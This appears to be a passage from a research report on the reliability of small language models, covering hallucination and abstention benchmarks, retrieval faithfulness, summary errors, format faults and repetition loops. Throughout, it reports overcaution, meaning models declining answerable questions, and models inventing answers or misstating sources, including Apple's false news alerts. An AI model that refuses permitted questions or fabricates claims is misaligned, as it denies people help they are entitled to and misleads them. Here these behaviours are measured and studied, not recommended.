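A model with a high non-hallucination score may answer very little. The highest accuracy of any model in the test was 15%, so LFM2.5-2.6B failed to answer at least 85% of the questions correctly. It declined or only partly answered 79% of the questions it didn't get right, which is between 67% and 79% of the whole test, depending on its exact accuracy.

The answers it did give were still unreliable. Even in the best case, at 15% accuracy, it would have got 18% of the questions wrong. About one in five of the newer 8-billion-parameter model's answers were right. That model would score better than if it had declined every question only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a quarter of the credit for a right one. For the older model, the penalty would have to be less than a tenth of the credit.

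The phone benchmark gives models a lot of credit for declining to answer. Accuracy and non-hallucination each make up half of its AA-Omniscience score, so a model that declined every question would score 50, while LFM2.5-2.6B can have scored at most 47. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* defends this choice by arguing that nobody expects small models to know obscure facts, but they need to be trustworthy about what they don't know. That is reasonable for someone who can look the answer up elsewhere. LFM2.5-2.6B ties for first overall, but three of its rivals would rank above it if the average left out AA-Omniscience.

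Liquid AI's announcement on Hugging Face, *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), reports a worse result for the model, an index of −29.5. This means the model answered at least 29.5% of the questions wrongly, whereas the 79% score allows for at most 21%. Different builds or settings may explain the gap, since Artificial Analysis tested a 4-bit version. On Liquid AI's figures, the model still scores higher than Qwen3.5-9B (−50.4) and Gemma 4 E2B (−74.5).

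### Questions about things that don't exist

Tests of real facts leave some doubt about whether a model had stored the answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, removed that doubt by inventing 62,411 terms and names, so that any substantive answer about them would be made up. They recombined parts of real terms and names to produce ones such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it arose or took place.

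Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model did not decline to answer. A second language model classified the replies, and its labels agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The table averages the rates for the four kinds of question.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented names of events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
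| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 21% |

In the Qwen3 family, size helps up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model does about as badly on names as the 1.7-billion one. The larger Llama model also does worse than the smaller one, but they come from different releases, so their training may differ.

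OpenAI has suggested one reason size could hurt. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. A large model may recognize the parts of an invented name and build an answer from them. But the smallest Qwen3 model does worse than the three mid-sized ones, so knowing less doesn't by itself make a model more cautious.

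Differences between model families are larger than any of these. Gemma 3 12B invented answers for 69% of the terms and 74% of the names, several times the rates of Qwen3 1.7B, a model one-seventh its size. Further training can also change the rate without changing the model's size. On invented medical terms, Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 90%, while MedGemma 4B, a version specialized in medicine, had a rate of 47%. But a version of Mistral 7B trained on legal text had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

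The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full set also hallucinated less when asked whether something existed (16% on average) than when asked what it meant (33%). A user checking an unfamiliar term with a small model is therefore better off asking first whether it exists.

Low rates on this test can also reflect a tendency to decline questions of any kind. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two of the best models, also declined more often than most when the questions were about real, common things. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as refusals and found that 11 still contained false or invented claims, such as a made-up accident offered as a possible alternative.

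### How a model comes to answer anyway

A model might guess because it has no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or because it has such a sign but doesn't act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found evidence for the second explanation in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used both questions with known answers and unanswerable questions, such as those about unsolved problems or passages that lacked the needed information.

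Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference means the model is about to answer. The difference predicted whether the full reply was an answer or a refusal 97.6% of the time.

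| Family and sizes | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 34% and 11% | 27% and 45% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 41% and 26% | 25% and 16% |
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 32% and 21% | 39% and 46% |
| Ministral 3, 3B and 14B | 24% and 36% | 29% and 9% |
| Phi-4, 4B and 14B | 32% and 16% | 21% and 37% |

The larger model gave fewer false answers in four of the five families, but in three of those it also declined more questions that it could have answered. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from greater caution. Only Gemma improved on both measures. In every family, though, the score difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger model.

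To find which parts of a model determine whether it answers or declines, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate part an adjustable gate and trained the gates to favor answering the answerable questions and declining the others. Parts whose gates resisted pressure to close promoted answers, and those whose gates resisted pressure to open promoted refusals. Typically, about 5% of a model's parts affected the choice. The parts promoting an answer tended to act in earlier layers, and support for answering built up through the first 80% of the model's depth. The parts promoting a refusal acted later and were often too weak to overcome that support.

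Strengthening the refusal parts up to threefold cut false answers from 30% to 20% but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42%. Adding a small network that took the activity of these parts as its input worked better. It made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the model did by default and cut needless refusals from 32% to 13%. It also improved decisions on two datasets it wasn't trained on, by 7 points on average, so it must have learned something more general than the style of unanswerable questions in its training data.

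None of these models has fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether smaller ones have a usable signal. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models for such a signal, using 500 trivia questions. They measured how well a model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, separated right answers from wrong ones. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pythia scored 0.58 at 160 million parameters, 0.75 at 1.4 billion and 0.76 at 6.9 billion.

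Almost all of the improvement came below 1.4 billion parameters. Many small models may therefore signal their own errors nearly as well as models several times their size. Developers could train them to act on that signal or use it to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. Below about 400 million parameters, the signal may be too weak for either.

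## Answering from a supplied text: retrieval and summaries

Developers can also put the missing fact in the prompt. A small model doesn't need to have stored the year a bridge opened if the prompt includes a page about the bridge. But it still has to find the year on that page, and it may add details that the page doesn't contain.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages, and a small network called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The software then pastes the few passages with the most similar vectors into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model writes the answer. Simpler systems instead rank passages by the words they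 share with the question.

The search itself can fail to find a passage that contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) searched 500,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Keyword search took 3.5 milliseconds per question and put a passage with the answer in its top five results 10.5% of the time. Vector search took about 230 milliseconds and did so 16.3% of the time. Both rates are low largely because the passages covered only 2% of English Wikipedia.

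Even when the search succeeds, the model has to pick out the relevant sentence, combine facts from several passages if the question requires it, and recognize when the passages don't contain the answer.

### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if the supplied text supports it, and correct if it is true of the world. Suppose the supplied page misprints the Eiffel Tower's completion date, 1889, as 1899. The faithful answer is then 1899, and a model could give the correct one only from memory. For a summary, or a question about a company's own contracts, the user needs a faithful answer. For general questions, retrieval can help only as far as the documents are accurate.

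### When the text contains the answer

In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) tested 17 compact models on 500 Russian questions. They skipped the search step and gave every model the right documents. Three language models then graded each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and faithfulness.

| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.58 |
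| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini without documents | 0.47 | – |

Qwen3 1.7B gave more correct answers with the documents than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did without them. On questions like these, retrieval can more than make up for the facts a small model lacks. Training matters too, since Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, did worse than every model tested below 3 billion parameters.

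The scores have some weaknesses. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 8B graded answers and were also among the models tested. Baturova and colleagues checked the graders on answers taken from unrelated questions, which are much easier to reject than an answer with one wrong date. A fifth of the questions needed only a yes or no, so models could get some right by guessing. Baturova and colleagues also didn't test the small models without documents, so we can't tell how much retrieval improved them.

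Some models replied to the Russian questions in English or in a mixture of languages. Such an answer may be correct and faithful but useless to the person who asked. The prompt did not tell the models to answer in Russian, so an explicit instruction might have prevented some of these cases. Apple (2025) describes another approach, training its phone model to reply in the language of the prompt by default.

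Pandey reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about some of the same models. For each of 756 questions, Pandey supplied a passage that contained the words of the correct answer. The table separates the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage from those it had answered wrongly.

| Model (4-bit) | Wrong without the passage, right with it | Right without the passage, wrong with it |
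|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0% | 100% (only 11 questions) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 42% |

Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 9% of the questions correctly without the passages. With them, it correctly answered 10% of the questions it had missed but got 57% of those it had answered correctly wrong, a net gain of 4 percentage points (0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 57). With passages from the ordinary vector search, its accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

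These figures probably understate how well the models read, because Pandey scored the answers by exact match. Counting correct answers that were worded differently would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 15% to about 21%.

The passages are a bigger problem. Pandey chose them because they contained the answer's words, but a passage that mentions Denmark doesn't necessarily say that Jutland is there. A collection covering 2% of Wikipedia is unlikely to hold a useful passage for 76% of the questions, the share for which Pandey found a match, so many of the matches may have been accidental. In that case, some of the refusals that Pandey counted as failures were the right response, and refusals made up 24% of the largest Qwen model's failures. Pandey acknowledges that accidental matches are possible, but found that removing the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed the results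 by at most 1 point.

Small models lost some correct answers when given passages, which suggests that unhelpful text distracts them from facts they can recall. Qwen2.5 3B scored 19.5% without passages and 12.0% with passages retrieved by vector search. When told to use the passages only if they helped, it still scored only 12.5%. Pandey suggests training small models specifically to use passages, or retrieving text only when the model probably lacks the answer, which requires a reliable measure of its confidence.

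Two other tests support the more favorable view. In *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers questions on corporate sustainability, Google's Gemma 4 E2B scored 0.784 for faithfulness, close to the best model's 0.822. E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but probably stores more than 3 billion, since the larger model in its family has 4.5 billion effective parameters and stores 8 billion. *RSAT* (2026) tested models that answer questions about tables and cite their evidence, and found that the choice of model family mattered most at the smallest sizes. A Qwen model of about 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.847 for faithfulness and a Llama model of about 1 billion scored 0.480, while the two families' models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.977 and 0.972.

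### When the documents don't contain the answer

A user may also ask about something the documents never mention. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models on such trap questions and on ordinary ones, processing 172 billion tokens in total. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it. A program could then grade every answer against the database, without a human or another model.

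Some questions asked for a fact from a single document, and others required combining facts from several, for example by counting or adding. A third type, trap questions, asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong, so it differs from the hallucination rate used elsewhere in this report.

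The table gives results for prompts of 32,000 tokens, the shortest length tested, at the setting that gave each model its best overall accuracy.

| Model | Found a single fact | Combined several facts | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 6% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 18% | 42% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro (3B) | 46% | 22% | 54% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (7B, 1B active) | 47% | 30% | 79% |
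| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 43% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 (newer version) | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| GLM 4.5 | 98% | 96% | 2% |

Only Llama 3.2 1B is clearly below 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B and Granite 4.0 H Micro are at or just above the limit.

Among these Llama models, the share of facts found rises steadily with size, from 15% for the smallest to 90% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Fabrication doesn't fall steadily with size, and the 70-billion-parameter model invented answers slightly more often than the smallest. Training can also make a difference. The newer version of Qwen3 4B fabricated less than half as often as the original and was much better at combining facts.

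When Roig chose the setting that minimized each model's fabrication, the rates fell into three groups. Seven large models stayed below 10%, a middle group ranged from 12% to 28%, and the rest were above 36%. Every model of about 3 billion parameters or fewer was in the worst group.

Roig's figures imply that about 34% of the test consists of trap questions, which the documents don't answer. A program that always replied "The documents don't say" would therefore score about 34%. The smallest models scored lower overall, with Llama 3.2 1B at 24.8% and Granite 4.0 H Tiny at 32.8%.

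Longer prompts made almost every model less accurate. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points among the 26 models that Roig also tested at 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 43% to 31%, while its fabrication rate rose from 42% to 57%. Eleven models could handle 200,000 tokens, and all of them had fabrication rates of at least 10%. The smallest, Qwen3 4B 2507, fell from 79% accuracy at the shortest length to 52%.

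A few models fabricated less with longer prompts, but that didn't mean they read better. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 40% to 32% at 128,000 tokens, while its overall accuracy fell by 10 points. Llama 3.2 1B's fabrication rate fell from 47% to 28%, and its overall score rose by 3.8 points. If the mix of questions stayed the same, the drop in fabrication alone should have added 6.5 points, so the model's accuracy on questions that had answers must have fallen from about 11% to 6%.

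Long prompts also caused some models to generate text endlessly, especially when the software always chose the most probable next token. Even at 32,000 tokens, this happened in 3.2% of Llama 3.2 3B's replies. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens cut the rate to 0.2%.

These results may overstate the losses in a typical phone application, because five passages of 100 words come to fewer than 1,000 tokens, far less than Roig's shortest prompt. The steep losses with longer prompts are a good reason to give a small model a few relevant passages instead of a whole collection of documents.

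### Summaries

Small models often misstate a text they are summarizing, even though it contains everything they need. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four models summarize news articles and chat conversations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark any words that conflicted with the source, and counted a summary as unfaithful if it had at least one marked passage. Their counts give the following shares of unfaithful summaries.

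| Model | CNN/Daily Mail news | XSum news | SAMSum chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 25% | 30% |

A summary can be wrong even when every person and object in it comes from the source. In one chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons for a birthday, and Robert tells Pam to text him the store's address. The model's summary said that Robert agreed to help "by providing the address of the store", which reverses who would give the address to whom. A check for names missing from the source would not catch this error.

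The smallest model's errors were often larger. GPT-4o marked an average of 43% of the tokens in that model's unfaithful chat summaries as unfaithful, compared with 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues didn't thoroughly check GPT-4o's marks against human judgment, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, both models below 3 billion parameters did worse than both larger ones on all three datasets.

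Further training helped a little. Huang and colleagues trained the models on faithful summaries while lowering the probability of words that GPT-4o had marked in unfaithful ones. Compared with training on the faithful summaries alone, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's consistency score on chats from 4.04 to 4.17 out of 5, and SmolLM2's from 4.17 to 4.34. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.58 without the extra step, so the technique closed only part of the gap. GPT-4o also assigned these scores, which could favor models trained on its marks, but a separate automatic measure improved as well.

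### Apple's news summaries

Apple used an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters to summarize emails, messages and notifications on its customers' phones (Apple, 2024). The model was compressed to an average of 3.7 bits per weight and had small add-on networks trained for these summaries. Human graders rated 750 responses for each use and preferred Apple's summaries overall to those of a comparable model. Apple acknowledged that the summaries occasionally dropped important nuance.

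In December 2024, Apple's AI summary feature showed some BBC readers a false alert, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The feature also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", according to the software developer Willison (2024). Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported.

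Willison understood the summaries to come from the 3-billion-parameter model on the phone, which fits Apple's description of the feature. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the model is at this report's size limit, not clearly below it, and a few widely shared mistakes don't give an error rate. The task may also have been unusually hard, because the feature condenses several notifications from an app into one sentence. In Roig's tests, small models did worst at combining facts.

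The false alerts came from summarization, so Apple can't blame them on people using the model for the wrong task. In 2025, Apple wrote that the model's successor was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" but excelled at summarization. That division of work is sensible for a model that can store few facts.

Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, now italicized and labeled as written by Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple said it had improved them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that users who switched them on also saw a red warning that read, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users who follow the warning are less likely to believe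 something false, but they have to read the original, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

Later tests still found unfaithful summaries. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the research group AI Forensics gave Apple's on-device model deliberately ambiguous texts, such as ones where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The model assigned an ambiguous pronoun to someone in a specific profession in 77% of 70,000 cases, and two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous scenarios, it invented a connection 15% of the time. AI Forensics designed these texts to provoke errors, so the rates don't apply to ordinary notifications.

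Apple has since replaced the model with another of 3 billion parameters. In Apple's own tests on general text prompts, human graders preferred the new model's answer 45.6% of the time and the old one's 23.3%. For its most capable devices, Apple also introduced a model that stores 20 billion parameters and activates 1 to 4 billion at a time.

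## Reasoning, instructions and the form of an answer

A small model can fail even when the prompt contains every fact it needs. It may get one step of a calculation wrong, not follow an instruction, or never finish its answer.

### How errors compound

Small differences in reliability per step grow quickly when one wrong step ruins the result, as the earlier example of 50-step tasks showed. Even with only ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time reaches a correct answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

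This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects a mistake. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives reasons to doubt the first two assumptions. When a prompt asked for several facts, accuracy fell by about 5% with each position in the list, and a run of errors made further errors more likely. Falling accuracy makes long answers less accurate than the calculation predicts, but clustered errors can make them more accurate, because the same number of errors then affects fewer answers. In the extreme case, a model that fails every step of one problem in twenty and no step of the others averages 95% per step and also gets 95% of the problems right.

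Self-correction can also raise or lower the success rate. If the 95% model repairs half of its wrong steps, its success rate on ten-step answers rises from 60% to 78%. If it repairs four in five, it matches the 99% model. But a model that checks its work may also spoil correct steps. If it repairs half of the wrong steps but spoils 2% of the correct ones, its success rate is only 64%. If it spoils more than about 2.6%, its success rate is lower than it would be without checking.

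Mistakes are harder to correct when a model keeps repeating them. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning model OpenThinker3-1.5B working on a contest problem about divisibility by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

### Ignored instructions

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, an announcement from January 2026, compares small models on three instruction-following tests. IFEval uses simple instructions, IFBench sets precise constraints on the output, and Multi-IF spreads instructions over several turns. The table shows scores out of 100 for models answering without reasoning.

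| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63 | 20 | 44 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | 80 | 21 | 44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 74 | 21 | 56 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct | 86 | 47 | 61 |

Llama 3.2 1B failed nearly half of even the simple instructions. Liquid AI's LFM2.5 1.2B Instruct is similar in size but scored three times as high on IFBench, so training matters a great deal here, although Liquid AI ran these tests itself. Skill at one set of instructions doesn't guarantee skill at another. Granite 4.0 1B scored almost as high as LFM2.5 on IFEval but less than half as high on IFBench.

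### Invalid JSON and wrong tool calls

A program that reads a model's output usually expects JSON that fits a schema, a description of the required fields and their types. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems each, including short sums and logic puzzles. When the prompt simply asked for JSON, 61.5% of the replies fitted the schema.

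Constrained decoding prevents invalid output by blocking any token that would break the schema. In Ray's test, it raised validity to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The loss was largest on sums, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Ray argues that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps and that a rigid schema leaves little room for them.

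In another of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All of the entries were valid with or without constrained decoding, but 91.5% were correct without it and only 48.0% with it. The model took about the same time in both cases, so a lack of space to write out its reasoning is a less likely explanation here. Almost all of the incorrect entries had the wrong duration. In one, a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute one, which a calendar would still accept.

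*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion from 14 tasks. Llama 3.2 1B produced valid output on 11 of them, and constrained decoding raised that to all 14. With the better of two tools, it also raised content accuracy from 0.771 to 0.986. The results probably differ from Ray's because many of Chavan's tasks involve copying or arranging information, while many of Ray's require reasoning. Ray also found one model that benefited, SmolLM2 1.7B, whose unconstrained JSON was especially poor.

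Constraints can't supply a step the model leaves out. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed this. Under one constraint tool, Llama 3.2 1B requested both, but its email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required fields were present.

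Large models also put wrong values in valid JSON. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time but got every value right in only 48.6% of its replies. Software can remove a small model's format errors, but a developer still has to test the values. Ray recommends letting the model answer freely and then converting the answer to the required format. This kept accuracy at 91.5% for the calendar entries, as expected when the conversion changes only the format.

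### When a format fault looks like a reasoning fault

A grader has to find the answer in a reply before marking it. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters solved 77% to 85% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Without guidance on the format, none of their replies was valid JSON, so a grader that accepted only JSON would have given them zero. The much larger GPT-4o got 84.3% of its answers right, and none of its replies was valid JSON either.

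Models below 3 billion parameters also give right answers in unusable forms. On Ray's arithmetic problems, 32.2% of replies had the right answer when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 3.3% had it in a usable form. Format faults made about nine in ten of the right answers unusable. Strict comparison can also mark right answers wrong. Chavan found 23 apparent content errors, but 10 of them disappeared once the grader ignored differences such as the full stop in "TechCorp Inc."

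Liquid AI's comparison may have a similar fault. Without reasoning, Qwen3 1.7B scored 70% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 34% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. With reasoning, it scored 82% on MATH-500 and 86% on GSM8K. A model that solves most competition problems should also solve most school problems, so the 34% probably reflects how the model presented its answers or how the grader extracted them. The jump from 34% to 86% would then greatly overstate how much reasoning helped.

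### Repetition loops

Repetition takes several forms. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes tight loops, in which a model repeats one phrase until it runs out of tokens, and lists whose entries all become the same answer. In a "doom loop", a reasoning model spends thousands of tokens going back over a point it can't resolve.

Pipis and colleagues measured how often models looped on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if a long sequence appeared at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. In another model family, the rates were 76% at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on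 harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues explain how imitation can cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A small model that can't tell the correct step from four other plausible ones splits the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has a 30% chance, so it becomes the most probable choice. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that each repetition then makes the next more probable, until the model has almost no chance of leaving the loop. The larger model continued without looping when Pipis and colleagues gave it the text from just before one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops.

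Other evidence on how size affects looping is mixed. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant link between the two across a range of models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found more endless generation in smaller models, but the smaller models it names have at least 4 billion parameters. The comparisons by Pipis and colleagues are better evidence about size because they compare models within the same family.

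Training can remove most loops without adding parameters. Liquid AI cut the looping rate of its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model from 15.74% to 0.36% by training it to prefer good answers over looping ones, then penalizing repetition during reinforcement learning. For an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, Liquid AI found the token that began each loop and trained the model to prefer other tokens there, which cut the rate from 10.2% to 1.4%. This training taught no mathematics or programming, but test scores also rose because the loops had kept the model from reaching answers it could already produce.

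Users who can't retrain a model have weaker remedies. Choosing tokens more randomly reduces loops, but OpenThinker3-1.5B still wrote much longer responses than the larger model. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which can damage program code, where repetition is normal. In one test from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a penalty of 1.15 did not harm code, but 22 of 30 attempts at a program ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax when the penalty was 1.30.

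### Contradictions and lost context

Long answers give a model more chances to contradict itself. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in generated stories increased roughly in proportion to length. It tested models far above 3 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-32B, so it gives no rate for small ones. If the pattern holds for them, asking for a shorter answer would be a simple way to reduce contradictions.

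A related measure is how well a reply fits the conversation so far. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) fine-tuned nine small models on banking conversations. Another language model then graded 6,000 replies from each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Continuity and understanding of context |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.36 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.36 |
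| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.59 |
| GPT-4.1 (not fine-tuned) | 4.08 |

The Llama models improve most between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter, since SmolLM3 3B and Gemma 3 4B both scored below 1.8. The models received a larger model's summary of the earlier conversation, so the scores don't measure how well they would follow the full text.

Small models do much worse when they have to call tools over several turns. *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 1.4% for Qwen3 0.6B, 16.9% for Qwen3 1.7B and 35.3% for Qwen3 4B. xLAM-2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model built for tool calling, reached 55.6%. These figures deserve some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which models got some of the other scores.

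Large models lose track of conversations too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared tasks given in one message with the same tasks revealed piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 30% to 40% lower on average when the task was revealed gradually, and the strongest commercial models of the time lost about as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Giving all the pieces in a single message did not cause the same loss, so the drop came from spreading them across turns. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new conversation and restate the whole request.

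A model that scores well on single prompts won't necessarily do well in a conversation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the models that did best with complete instructions sometimes lost more performance than others when the instructions came in pieces. Training on longer conversations can help. In *TurnWise* (2026), it improved a 7-billion-parameter model's replies at every turn and slowed their decline in quality.

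### Unfinished answers

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats running out of tokens before reaching an answer as a third outcome, separate from a right or wrong answer. It adapts competing-risks analysis, a method used in medical statistics for patients who may experience one of several events, or none before the study ends. Here the events are a right answer and a wrong one. For any token limit, the probabilities of right, wrong and unfinished add up to 1.

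Ten models each answered 1,387 competition problems ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and reasoning modes off. These shares come from the counts for four of the models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

When Qwen3.5 9B finished an answer, it was right 98% of the time, as often as Gemma 4 31B. A test that counted only finished answers would rate them equal, although Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on all questions was 9 percentage points lower. Ordinary accuracy, however, counts wrong and unfinished answers alike. Nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's failures were wrong answers, while more than four in five of Qwen3.5 9B's were unfinished. An unfinished answer is less likely to mislead anyone, and a higher limit might let the model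 finish unless it is stuck in a loop.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how quickly unfinished responses reach a correct answer as they get longer. For every model, this rate rose early and then fell. Software could use such estimates to decide when to stop generating a response. The study included no model with fewer than 3 billion parameters in total, so the rates for smaller models may differ.

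Phone users may set a much tighter limit, because they have to wait for every token, and that can change which model is best. Artificial Analysis recalculated its phone scores, cutting off each answer at the number of tokens the model could generate in one minute on an iPhone 17 Pro. LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 63 to 38. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which had tied with it for first place, fell to 18, because it could generate only about 850 tokens in a minute, too few to finish most of its reasoning. The new leader was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with 47.

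### What reasoning training has changed

Developers usually teach a small model to reason by training it on worked solutions, often written by a larger model. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. LFM2.5-2.6B scored more than 90% on MATH-500 when Artificial Analysis tested it in August 2026. It also scored 59% on IFBench, the highest of any model measured on the iPhone.

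The loops in OpenThinker3-1.5B show a weakness of copying a larger model's solutions. The small model learns what reasoning looks like but doesn't always learn which step comes next. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) describes another method, in which the company trained separate specialists from an early version of the model in areas such as mathematics, code and following instructions. The final model then wrote its own answers, and the relevant specialist gave feedback on each token, so the model learned from the situations its own choices led to, including its mistakes. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, it carried out multi-step tasks inside real agent programs.

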